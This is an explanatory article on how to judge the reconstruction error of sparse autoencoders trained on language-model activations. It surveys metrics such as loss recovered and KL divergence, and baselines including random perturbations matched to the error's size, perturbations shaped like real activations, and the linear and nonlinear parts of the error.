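# Baselines for judging sparse autoencoder error: random perturbations, PCA and untrained models

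## What sparse autoencoder error is, and why it needs a comparison

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal vectors of a larger network, usually a language model, as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, so that a vector of several hundred unlabelled numbers becomes a short list of concepts. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable components. In practice, the sums do not match the original vectors exactly. The difference is the SAE's error, and researchers have not agreed on how large an error is too large.

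### Activations and the autoencoder

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token. An activation vector (or activation) is the list of numbers for one token at one chosen point in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8 or the output of one MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

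Single entries of an activation are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. These directions must overlap, but they stay distinguishable because only a few features are present at a time. SAE training therefore favours sums with few terms.

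For an activation $x$, an SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder, which produces a vector $z$ with one entry for each latent (hidden unit) of the SAE. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these entries to zero. The decoder on the right multiplies each remaining entry by that latent's decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary, which usually has many more vectors than the activation has entries. The largest SAE that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had 16 million latents.

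The original training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty $\lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, rewards sparsity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared error. For a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser SAE normally has a larger error.

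Most variants change the function $\sigma$. ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values on each token and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keep an average of $k$ values per token across a batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), set everything below a learned threshold to zero and leave larger values unchanged.

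The choice affects what the error consists of. The L1 penalty in the loss above grows with the size of latent values as well as their number, so it pushes all of them towards zero. Part of a ReLU SAE's error therefore comes from the penalty and would remain even if the dictionary contained every right direction. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs need no such penalty, and JumpReLU SAEs penalize only the number of active latents. Even so, better training may not be able to remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large SAEs and got a substantially better fit when they included a constant term, which represents error that remains however many latents are added. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse sum captures badly.

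### Measuring the error in the activation

The reconstruction error on one token is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, and its length is $\varepsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2$. Since a larger budget of active latents makes a small error easier to reach, researchers report it next to L0, the average number of latents active on a token:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z \rVert_0.$$

A raw length means little by itself, because activations differ in scale between models and layers. Explained variance removes the scale:

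$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation. Some papers report the fraction on the right without subtracting it from 1, under the name "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalized MSE".

Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much the model's later layers depend on it. Suppose that activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and that an SAE reproduces the first perfectly and drops the second. It explains 99% of the variance. If the model uses the second direction to represent which language the text is in, the SAE has lost something important, but its score is only one percentage point below perfect.

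An SAE can also score well without explaining anything about the model. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly while being as sparse as possible, with one latent active at a time. It would store a separate direction for every activation that ever occurs. They regard good reconstruction at a given L0 as necessary but not sufficient.

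### Measuring the effect on the model

Splicing measures how the SAE's error affects the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model up to the SAE's layer, replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers on it. The predictions usually get worse, and the increase in cross-entropy loss measures by how much. This loss, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the plain increase in this loss as their main measure of fidelity.

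Many papers convert the increase into a percentage, the loss recovered. In the notation of Karvonen and colleagues it is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ the loss after setting the activation to zero. A score of 100% means that splicing cost nothing, and 0% means that the SAE was no better than wiping out the activation.

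A large $H_0$ can make an SAE look more faithful than it is. Take a model with an original loss of 2, a loss of 3 with the SAE spliced in, and a loss of 13 with the activation zeroed. Loss recovered is $(3 - 13)/(2 - 13) = 10/11$, or about 91%, even though the SAE raises the loss by a full nat. That increase lowers the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token from about 13.5% to 5%. The score is high only because zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model is so destructive. A loss of 13 is worse than that of a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which would be about 10.8. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would have recovered 50%.

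Published SAEs show the same distortion. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports results for two SAEs on the MLPs of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, that each average 51 active latents. Splicing in the one at layer 16 raises the loss from 1.9698 to 1.9777, and splicing in the one at layer 20 raises it to 1.9774. The increases are nearly identical, but the SAEs score 80% and 94% respectively, because zeroing the MLP output raises the loss about three times as much at layer 20 as at layer 16.

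Gao and colleagues ran into the problem at a much larger scale. Their 16-million-latent SAE has a loss recovered of 98.2%, but they think it more natural to ask how much compute one would need to train a language model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE spliced in. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE matches a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. I think the second figure is more informative, but it requires a scaling curve for the model family, which outside researchers often lack.

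### The dispute over KL divergence

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers a measure that covers the whole distribution, the KL divergence. If $P$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $Q$ the distribution after splicing, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

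where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge.

Gurnee uses KL divergence because a faithful reconstruction should preserve all the probabilities, and loss recovered can miss large changes in them. Suppose the original model gives 50% to the correct token, 40% to a second and 10% to a third, and splicing in the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the second and third. The loss on this token doesn't change, so loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 nats.

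One commenter on the post doubted that SAEs ought to be so faithful. The commenter argued that an SAE has probably missed behaviour worth explaining if splicing it in lowers the probability of the correct token, but that a change which only moves probability among other tokens may be noise that an explanation can safely leave out. The commenter was torn, because one might also want to understand a model that is confidently wrong, and an SAE that changes how it is wrong. Gurnee replied that KL divergence is a reasonable compromise because it gives little weight to tokens to which the original model gave low probability. He added that the objection is a reason to have good baselines, which would show how much change to treat as noise.

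Neither measure is enough to determine what value is acceptable. A KL divergence of 0.42 quantifies how far apart two distributions are, but we can't tell from that number alone whether a competent SAE with the same L0 should have achieved a lower one.

### Scoring the latents

Reconstruction is only half of what people want from an SAE. The latents should also be intelligible, and since nobody can inspect millions of them by hand, a language model does the grading. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the grader reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of it. It then receives new passages, some that activate the latent and some random controls, and predicts from the description alone which ones will activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the resulting auto-interpretability score as

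$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m],$$

the share of $M$ test passages on which the prediction $\hat{y}_m$ matches the truth $y_m$.

The score from guessing on this scale depends on the mix of passages. With equal numbers of activating and control passages, a coin toss earns 0.5 on average. If only two in ten activate the latent, a grader that always answers "no" earns 0.8. In the method used by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the grader predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, so uninformative guesses score zero on average. A 0.7 from one method is therefore not equivalent to a 0.7 from the other.

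Descriptions can also score well while being too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave the description "fires on every *stop*" a high score because it mostly rewarded descriptions for covering cases where the feature fires, and only slightly penalized them for covering cases where it doesn't.

All these numbers are proxies for the quality of an SAE, which no one can measure directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the SAEBench metrics, defines that quality as how well the SAE's latent directions line up with semantically meaningful features. There is no list of a real language model's true features to check those directions against.

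### Null comparisons

Without such a list, researchers can still make a null comparison, in which they keep some properties of the thing under study, randomise the rest, and see whether the score changes. A medical statistician does the same by shuffling the labels "treated" and "untreated" among patients. The shuffle keeps every patient's outcome and removes only its link with the treatment, so any apparent benefit that remains after the shuffle cannot be due to the treatment.

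In a random baseline, the properties the experimenter holds fixed matter as much as the random ones. A random vector with the same length as an SAE's error may differ from it in many other ways, any of which could account for a difference in the score. If an SAE and its baseline score the same, the SAE may have learned nothing of interest, or the metric may be unable to detect what it learned.

With SAEs, one can randomise the error, the dictionary or the model. Randomising the error means replacing the reconstruction with a random point at the same distance $\varepsilon$ from the original activation, as Gurnee did in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. This tests whether the SAE's error does more damage than a random error of the same size. If it does, the SAE's errors are in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive.

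Randomising the dictionary does not change the language model or its activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) train SAEs whose encoder or decoder vectors stay at or near their random starting values while the other parts adapt. This tests whether an SAE needs learned directions to score well. They argue that if a metric reliably shows that an SAE has found meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should beat these SAEs on it by a wide margin.

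The remaining option is to randomise the model itself. When the method was new, Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in theory reflect structure in the text that is irrelevant to what the network does. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from word to word when it processes real text. Training an SAE on those activations and scoring it in the usual way shows whether the score depends on anything the language model learned in training.

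## Random perturbations of the same size in GPT-2 small

Wes Gurnee's March 2024 experiment started the debate over whether SAE errors do more harm than their size suggests. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, he reported that at every layer of the residual stream, the SAE reconstruction did more damage on average than a random point at the same distance $\varepsilon$ from the original activation.

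### The substitutions

Most of Gurnee's experiments used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had published for GPT-2 small, one for each of the model's 12 layers. The model's residual stream has 768 entries, and each SAE has 32 times as many latents. The *6-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, lists 24,576 latents for the layer 6 SAE and places it at the residual stream entering that layer. According to the model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty.

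Gurnee tested on 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in all. In each run he replaced the activations for every token at a single layer, then measured the KL divergence from the original prediction and the increase in loss.

The main baseline is a random point at distance $\varepsilon$. If $u$ is a random vector of length 1, with every direction equally likely, the replacement is

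$$x_\varepsilon = x + \varepsilon u.$$

The random perturbation for each token has the same size, $\varepsilon$, as the SAE's error on that token and differs from it only in direction. A token that the SAE reconstructs badly therefore gets a large perturbation.

One might object that distance is the wrong thing to match. Later layers could care more about the angle between the replacement and the original, which researchers usually report as a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). Gurnee therefore also used random vectors at the same angle $\theta$ to the original as the SAE reconstruction. Such a vector has the form

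$$x_\theta = r\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} + \sin\theta\,u_\perp\right),$$

where $u_\perp$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $x$, and $r$ is the length of the result. He tried two lengths, that of the original activation and that of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

With the reconstruction's length, this is the strictest control in the experiment. By the law of cosines,

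$$\lVert x_\theta - x\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + r^2 - 2r\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta,$$

so two vectors with the same length and the same angle to $x$ are also at the same distance from it. Setting $r = \lVert\hat{x}\rVert$ matches all three properties at once. The random vector then differs from the reconstruction only in which of the 767 dimensions at right angles to $x$ it moves along.

The remaining substitutions test the effect of length. The L1 penalty shrinks latent values, so reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, and that alone might disrupt the model. To isolate this effect, Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the length of the reconstruction. He also rescaled the reconstruction to the length of the original, which leaves only the difference in direction.

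| Replacement for $x$ | Length | Angle to $x$ | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | $\lVert\hat{x}\rVert$ | $\theta$ | high |
| Reconstruction at the original's length | $\lVert x\rVert$ | $\theta$ | slightly higher still |
| Random point at distance $\varepsilon$ | varies | varies | much lower |
| Random vector at angle $\theta$ | $\lVert x\rVert$ or $\lVert\hat{x}\rVert$ | $\theta$ | much lower |
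| Original at the reconstruction's length | $\lVert\hat{x}\rVert$ | 0 | almost zero |

### Results for the residual stream

The average KL divergence of the SAE reconstruction was 2.2 to 4.5 times that of a random point at the same distance, depending on the layer. The reconstruction also increased the loss about 2 to 4 times as much as the random point did, so the SAE hurt the prediction of the correct token as well as moving probability among wrong ones.

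Matching the angle instead of the distance made little difference. A random vector in a space with this many dimensions is almost at right angles to $x$, so a random point at the same distance as the reconstruction is also at nearly the same angle. Suppose an activation has length 1, and its reconstruction has length 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. The reconstruction is then at distance 0.436. Moving the activation by 0.436 at right angles gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.917, close to the reconstruction's 0.9. Gurnee used the random point at distance $\varepsilon$ for the rest of his tests.

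Changing only the length had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because each part of a GPT-2 layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Restoring the reconstruction to full length made the results slightly worse, which Gurnee attributes to the stretched vector's larger squared error. In the example above, the closest vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original has length 0.9, so stretching it to length 1 increases the distance from 0.436 to 0.447.

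These two controls rule out overall shrinkage as the cause of the gap, but not uneven shrinkage. If the L1 penalty cuts one latent's value by half and another's by a tenth, the weighted sum of their decoder vectors changes direction as well as length, and rescaling the whole vector cannot correct the direction.

### Correlated errors and single tokens

When every token in a passage is replaced at once, another possible explanation for the greater damage is that SAE errors add up across tokens, even if each one alone is no worse than a random error. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, sums contributions from many positions. Independent random errors tend to cancel in that sum, but errors that point in a similar direction on every token do not. The average of 100 independent errors of equal length is about a tenth as long as each error, while the average of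 100 identical errors is as long as each one.

Gurnee tested this by replacing only the activation of token 32 and measuring the KL divergence over the next 16 tokens, averaged over 16,000 passages. All the KL divergences fell, as expected with 127 of 128 tokens left intact. For tokens 32 and 33, the SAE reconstruction still had more than twice the KL divergence of the random point at every layer, except for token 33 when the replacement was at layer 11. Layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 small, where only one round of attention is left to carry the change from one token to the next.

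He also looked at individual tokens. For the token at position 48 in several passages, he drew 500 random points at distance $\varepsilon$ from the layer-6 activation and compared their KL divergences with that of the SAE reconstruction. Many reconstructions had a KL divergence near the average of the random points, but many others were far above it, measured in standard deviations. The 2.2 to 4.5 range therefore describes a typical token poorly. A few extreme tokens don't explain the range either. In histograms covering all the tokens, the whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the SAE than for the random points, so bad reconstructions must be common, though far from universal.

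Gurnee found no simple rule for which tokens have large gaps. The gap varied with position in the passage and grew with the size of the reconstruction error. It correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers, so a token that one SAE handles badly is likely to be handled badly by SAEs at other layers too. The 20 tokens with the largest average gap at layer 6 looked rare. However, the ranking included any token that occurred at least five times, and an average over five occurrences is noisy enough to put rare tokens at either end of the list by chance. Across all tokens, frequency and gap were uncorrelated. Gurnee concluded that the failures depend more on context than on the token itself.

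### Attention outputs

The result was weaker for attention outputs. Gurnee repeated the basic comparison on another group's SAEs, which reconstruct the combined outputs of the attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel) in each layer of GPT-2 small. The KL divergence of the reconstruction was only 0.9 to 1.7 times that of the random baseline, so in at least one layer the SAE's error was slightly less harmful than a random error of the same size. A larger share of the difference also came from the change in length, though this depended on the layer.

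He had expected a smaller gap. An attention SAE replaces only the output of one part of one layer and leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged, whereas a residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of everything that all earlier layers have written. This explains why attention SAEs do less damage in absolute terms. It explains the smaller ratio less well, because randomly perturbing an attention output also leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

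### Why a random direction does so little

The damage done by the random points depends on the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Take any fixed direction that the model's later layers might read, and let $c$ be the cosine between it and a random direction. In 768 dimensions one can choose 768 directions at right angles to one another, and the squares of a vector's cosines with all of them add up to 1. A random vector favours none of them, so each square averages 1/768, and the typical size of the cosine is

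$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[c^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036.$$

A random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the activation's component along any given direction by about $0.036\,\varepsilon$. An error of the same length pointing along that direction would change it by $\varepsilon$, about 28 times as much.

The effect on the KL divergence is greater still. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation, the KL divergence is approximately

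$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the prediction is to each direction. Doubling a small perturbation thus roughly quadruples its KL divergence. Averaging over all directions of a perturbation with length $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/(2 \cdot 768)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities along 768 perpendicular directions. As long as the approximation holds, the random baseline measures the average sensitivity of the model over all the dimensions of its residual stream, including any that it hardly uses. A ratio of 4.5 means that the SAE's errors lie in directions to which the model is 4.5 times as sensitive as to an average one.

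Put this way, the finding is less strange than the word "pathological" suggests, and one commenter on Gurnee's post took it as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. Suppose later layers read the activation along many feature directions and ignore small readings. A network would need to do this to suppress interference if it packed many overlapping features into few dimensions. Adding a random vector changes every reading slightly, and the model filters out most of those changes. An SAE that has learned the right directions but gets the latent values slightly wrong concentrates its error along the directions that later layers read.

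The commenter was unsure how well this argument applies to an SAE whose directions are also imperfect, and proposed testing whether changing the latent values a little, without changing how many are active, does more damage than a random change of the same length. Gurnee liked the argument but thought the truth was more complicated. As he understood it, SAE reconstructions should always be far out in the tail of the random draws, but many of them were not in the 500-draw test.

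### Gurnee's explanations

Gurnee did not claim to know the cause, but the first possibility he listed was that random perturbations are a bad baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions in which most activations occupy only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. A random perturbation puts about half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. By the approximation above, an error of the same size confined to the other 500 would have twice the KL divergence, even if nothing were wrong with the SAE's error except its size. For this effect alone to produce a ratio of 4.5, the model would have to ignore about 78% of its dimensions. Later researchers responded to this objection by drawing random perturbations that match the spread of real activations.

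His other suggestions concern what SAEs fail to represent. Some features may be dense, meaning that they are present on most tokens, and an L1 penalty discourages an SAE from representing them. GPT-2 small's encoding of a token's position in the text takes up about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active latents on every token to reproduce it. Other features occur together. A passage about Central Park may also involve New York City, New York State and the United States, and a date may need latents for the day, the month, the year and the decade. An SAE limited to a few active latents would represent some of these features accurately and drop the rest. The model may predict better with a noisy version of all of them, which is roughly what a random perturbation leaves.

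Another possible explanation is that some features are not directions, in which case a sum of directions cannot capture them well. The SAEs may also have had too little training, or the problem may be that every layer's SAE had the same number of latents and about the same L0, although the number of features probably varies with depth. Finally, GPT-2 itself may be unusual. Gurnee tested SAEs from two groups, but both had trained them on that model, and he asked readers to try others.

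### Replications

Logan Riggs reported a partial replication in a comment on the post. He tested the MLP and attention outputs of the first two layers in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, a smaller open model. His random perturbations matched the SAE reconstruction's cosine similarity to the original activation instead of its distance from it.

Riggs got a different result at one site, the attention output of GPT-2's first layer. The random perturbation caused a very large KL divergence there, and one of his random baselines reached about 2.6 nats. His SAE had a KL divergence of 0.46 at that site, which was itself higher than the value Gurnee had shown. Riggs then added noise at a range of cosine similarities and measured the loss. The first attention output was much less robust than the others, and its loss rose sharply after a very small change in angle.

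Riggs thought both results were probably right, and that his SAE had a low cosine similarity at this layer, so the matching random vector was far from the original. He suggested that SAEs may do better than random perturbations when the error is large and worse when it is small, which is the range that matters for a good SAE. If so, the ratio between the two depends on the size of the error, and a single figure per layer is of limited use. His replication did not cover the residual stream, where Gurnee had found the large gap.

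Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the residual-stream analysis, again on about 2 million tokens. They confirmed Gurnee's finding that Bloom's SAEs change the prediction significantly more than isotropic random perturbations of the same size do. They also found the gap in a second family of residual-stream SAEs with various values of L0, so it is not specific to Bloom's training run. Their main interest was whether the gap remains with a more realistic baseline.

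All of these tests used GPT-2 small or a smaller model. Nobody seems to have published an equal-distance comparison on a larger model in 2025 or 2026, although an obscure one may exist. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs either, which have replaced L1 SAEs in much research. The ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 is well supported for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, but there is too little evidence to treat it as a property of SAEs in general.

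### How much of the error is predictable

Gurnee also concluded more broadly that SAE errors are systematic, not random. There is evidence for this from much larger models. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied published JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are open models from Google and Meta. (Smith is the same Logan Riggs who had tried to replicate Gurnee's result.) Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation. They did not compare the errors with random vectors of the same length.

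The SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation alone, so anyone who has the SAE and the activation can calculate the error exactly. A linear map is much more limited because each entry of its output is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant. It could predict the error completely if the SAE reproduced some directions perfectly and always dropped the others, but it could predict nothing if the errors behaved like random noise unrelated to the activation.

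Engels and colleagues fitted such maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. According to their abstract, the maps predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). But the share of variance explained ranged from 15% to 72% for the error vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length, depending on the model, layer and SAE. Predictions of the vector were worse for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0.

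The result about length is the more striking of the two, but it bears less on Gurnee's experiment. On every token, his random points were as far from the original as the SAE reconstruction was, so the length of their error was equally predictable. They differed in direction, because a linear map can predict a good part of the direction of an SAE's error but none of the direction of an isotropic perturbation.

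Shrinkage alone does not explain the maps' predictions of the error. The reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the originals, and an SAE that returned 90% of every activation would have a perfectly linear error. But if the maps had only corrected for this shrinkage, their predictions would have pointed along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The cosine similarity was about 0.5, so roughly three quarters of a prediction's squared length was at right angles to the activation.

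### The linear and nonlinear parts

The maps give a way to split the error in two. If $B$ is the best linear map from activations to errors, then

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of the Gemma models, SAEs with more latents but the same L0 had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed about constant relative to the variance of the activations. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. The larger SAEs also reconstructed tokens poorly in mostly the same contexts as the smaller ones. Gurnee had similarly found that the same tokens were poorly reconstructed at different layers.

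They attribute the linear error largely to features that the SAE has not learned yet, together with dense structure of the kind Gurnee had in mind. Adding latents removes the unlearned features from the error. They suggest that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE itself, which gets the values and directions of its latents slightly wrong. To check this, they passed SAE reconstructions through the SAE again as artificial activations, adding known amounts of noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimates of the two kinds of error correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed on artificial activations built from random vectors, so its success depends on structure in the SAE directions that random vectors lack.

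Further tests support the same conclusion, but less decisively. One test took a layer-20 SAE whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE trained on the nonlinear half left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear half, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic interpretability. If the nonlinear error contained many unlearned features, a new SAE should have found them more easily. Another test searched for better latent values than the encoder's, keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, which is some evidence against the idea that wrong latent values cause most of the nonlinear error, unless the search makes mistakes similar to the encoder's.

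To measure the effect on the loss, Engels and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of its error, then compared the loss with that of the reconstruction alone. Each part recovered about as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest, with the linear part perhaps recovering slightly more. Later layers therefore do not filter out the nonlinear error as harmless noise, and making the SAE wider does little to reduce it in the middle layers of these models.

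## Random perturbations shaped like real activations

Gurnee suspected that isotropic perturbations are too mild a baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. Lee and Heimersheim reran his comparison with random perturbations whose directions follow the spread of real activations. They found that these did much more damage than isotropic ones and, in the layer they studied most closely, about as much as the SAE's error. How much less concerning this makes the SAE's error depends on why isotropic perturbations do so little harm. They may miss the directions in which activations vary, or the model may actively filter out noise that matches none of its features.

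### The second-order approximation

The quadratic formula for KL divergence used earlier comes from expanding the log-probabilities around the original activation. Let $P_x(t)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ when the activation is $x$. A small change $\delta$ to the activation changes the log-probability of each token by approximately

$$\ln P_{x+\delta}(t) - \ln P_x(t) \approx g_t^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_t\,\delta,$$

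where $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability (its slope along each dimension) and $H_t$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The KL divergence is minus the average of this change, with each token weighted by $P_x(t)$. The gradient term drops out of the average because $P_x(t)\,g_t$ is the gradient of the probability itself, and the gradients of probabilities that always sum to 1 must sum to zero. The second derivatives of the probabilities also sum to zero, and since $P_x(t)\,H_t$ equals the second derivative of the probability minus $P_x(t)\,g_t g_t^{\top}$, what remains is

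$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_t P_x(t)\,g_t g_t^{\top}.$$

Statisticians call $F$ the Fisher information matrix. The product $\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$ is the average squared change in log-probability, so the model is sensitive to a direction if moving along it changes the log-probabilities of likely tokens.

For isotropic perturbations in $d$ dimensions, this gives the average of $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/(2d)$ mentioned earlier.

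For an activation-shaped perturbation, one draws a random vector with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of real activations and rescales it to length $\varepsilon$. The average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

The rescaling makes this second formula less exact. It is a good approximation when many directions share the variance but a poor one when a few dominate, because the length of the random vector then varies a lot between draws.

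Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances of the activations along their principal directions, and let $f_i$ be the model's sensitivity along direction $i$. The isotropic formula contains the plain average of the $f_i$, while the activation-shaped formula contains their variance-weighted average, $\sum_i \lambda_i f_i / \sum_i \lambda_i$. Activation-shaped perturbations therefore do more damage than isotropic ones only if the model tends to be more sensitive along the directions in which its activations vary most.

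That is plausible but not guaranteed. If two directions have variances of 99 and 1, and the model is nine times as sensitive along the second ($f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 9$), the plain average is 5 and the weighted average is 1.08, so the activation-shaped perturbation is milder. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that SAEs tend to neglect features of this kind, which have small values but strongly influence the output, because SAEs train on activation values alone.

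The more favourable case is Gurnee's imagined space of 1,000 dimensions, half of which the model ignores. If the model has equal sensitivity $f$ to each of the other 500 and activations vary only within them, isotropic perturbations have an average effect of $\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon^2 f$ and activation-shaped ones $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 f$. More generally, if the model uses $k$ of $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the activation-shaped effect to the isotropic one is $d/k$. With $d = 768$, as in GPT-2 small, Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require the model to use about 349 to 171 dimensions.

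These figures are illustrative and don't estimate how many dimensions GPT-2 small uses. A real model's sensitivities have no sharp cut-off, and the ratio depends heavily on how they decline. If variance and sensitivity both fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{i}$ across 768 directions, the ratio is about 1.9, but if both fall in proportion to $1/i$, it is about 24. Moderately uneven activations could thus account for everything Gurnee saw. Sensitivities are uneven in larger models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured response by KL divergence and found differences of up to a factor of about 70 between the most and least responsive directions they tested.

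### Plateaus and the limits of the approximation

The approximation holds only for small perturbations, and SAE errors may not be small enough. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 1, for the last token of 10-token passages. In one version of the experiment, they kept the activation's length fixed and rotated it towards a random vector. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, then climbed steeply. A 40-degree rotation moves the end of the vector by $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ times its length, so the flat region is wide.

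Heimersheim and Mendel call this region an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones; the KL divergence rose immediately. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study the same phenomenon in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They report that stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes, the pieces of activation space on which a network's MLPs act as a single linear function.

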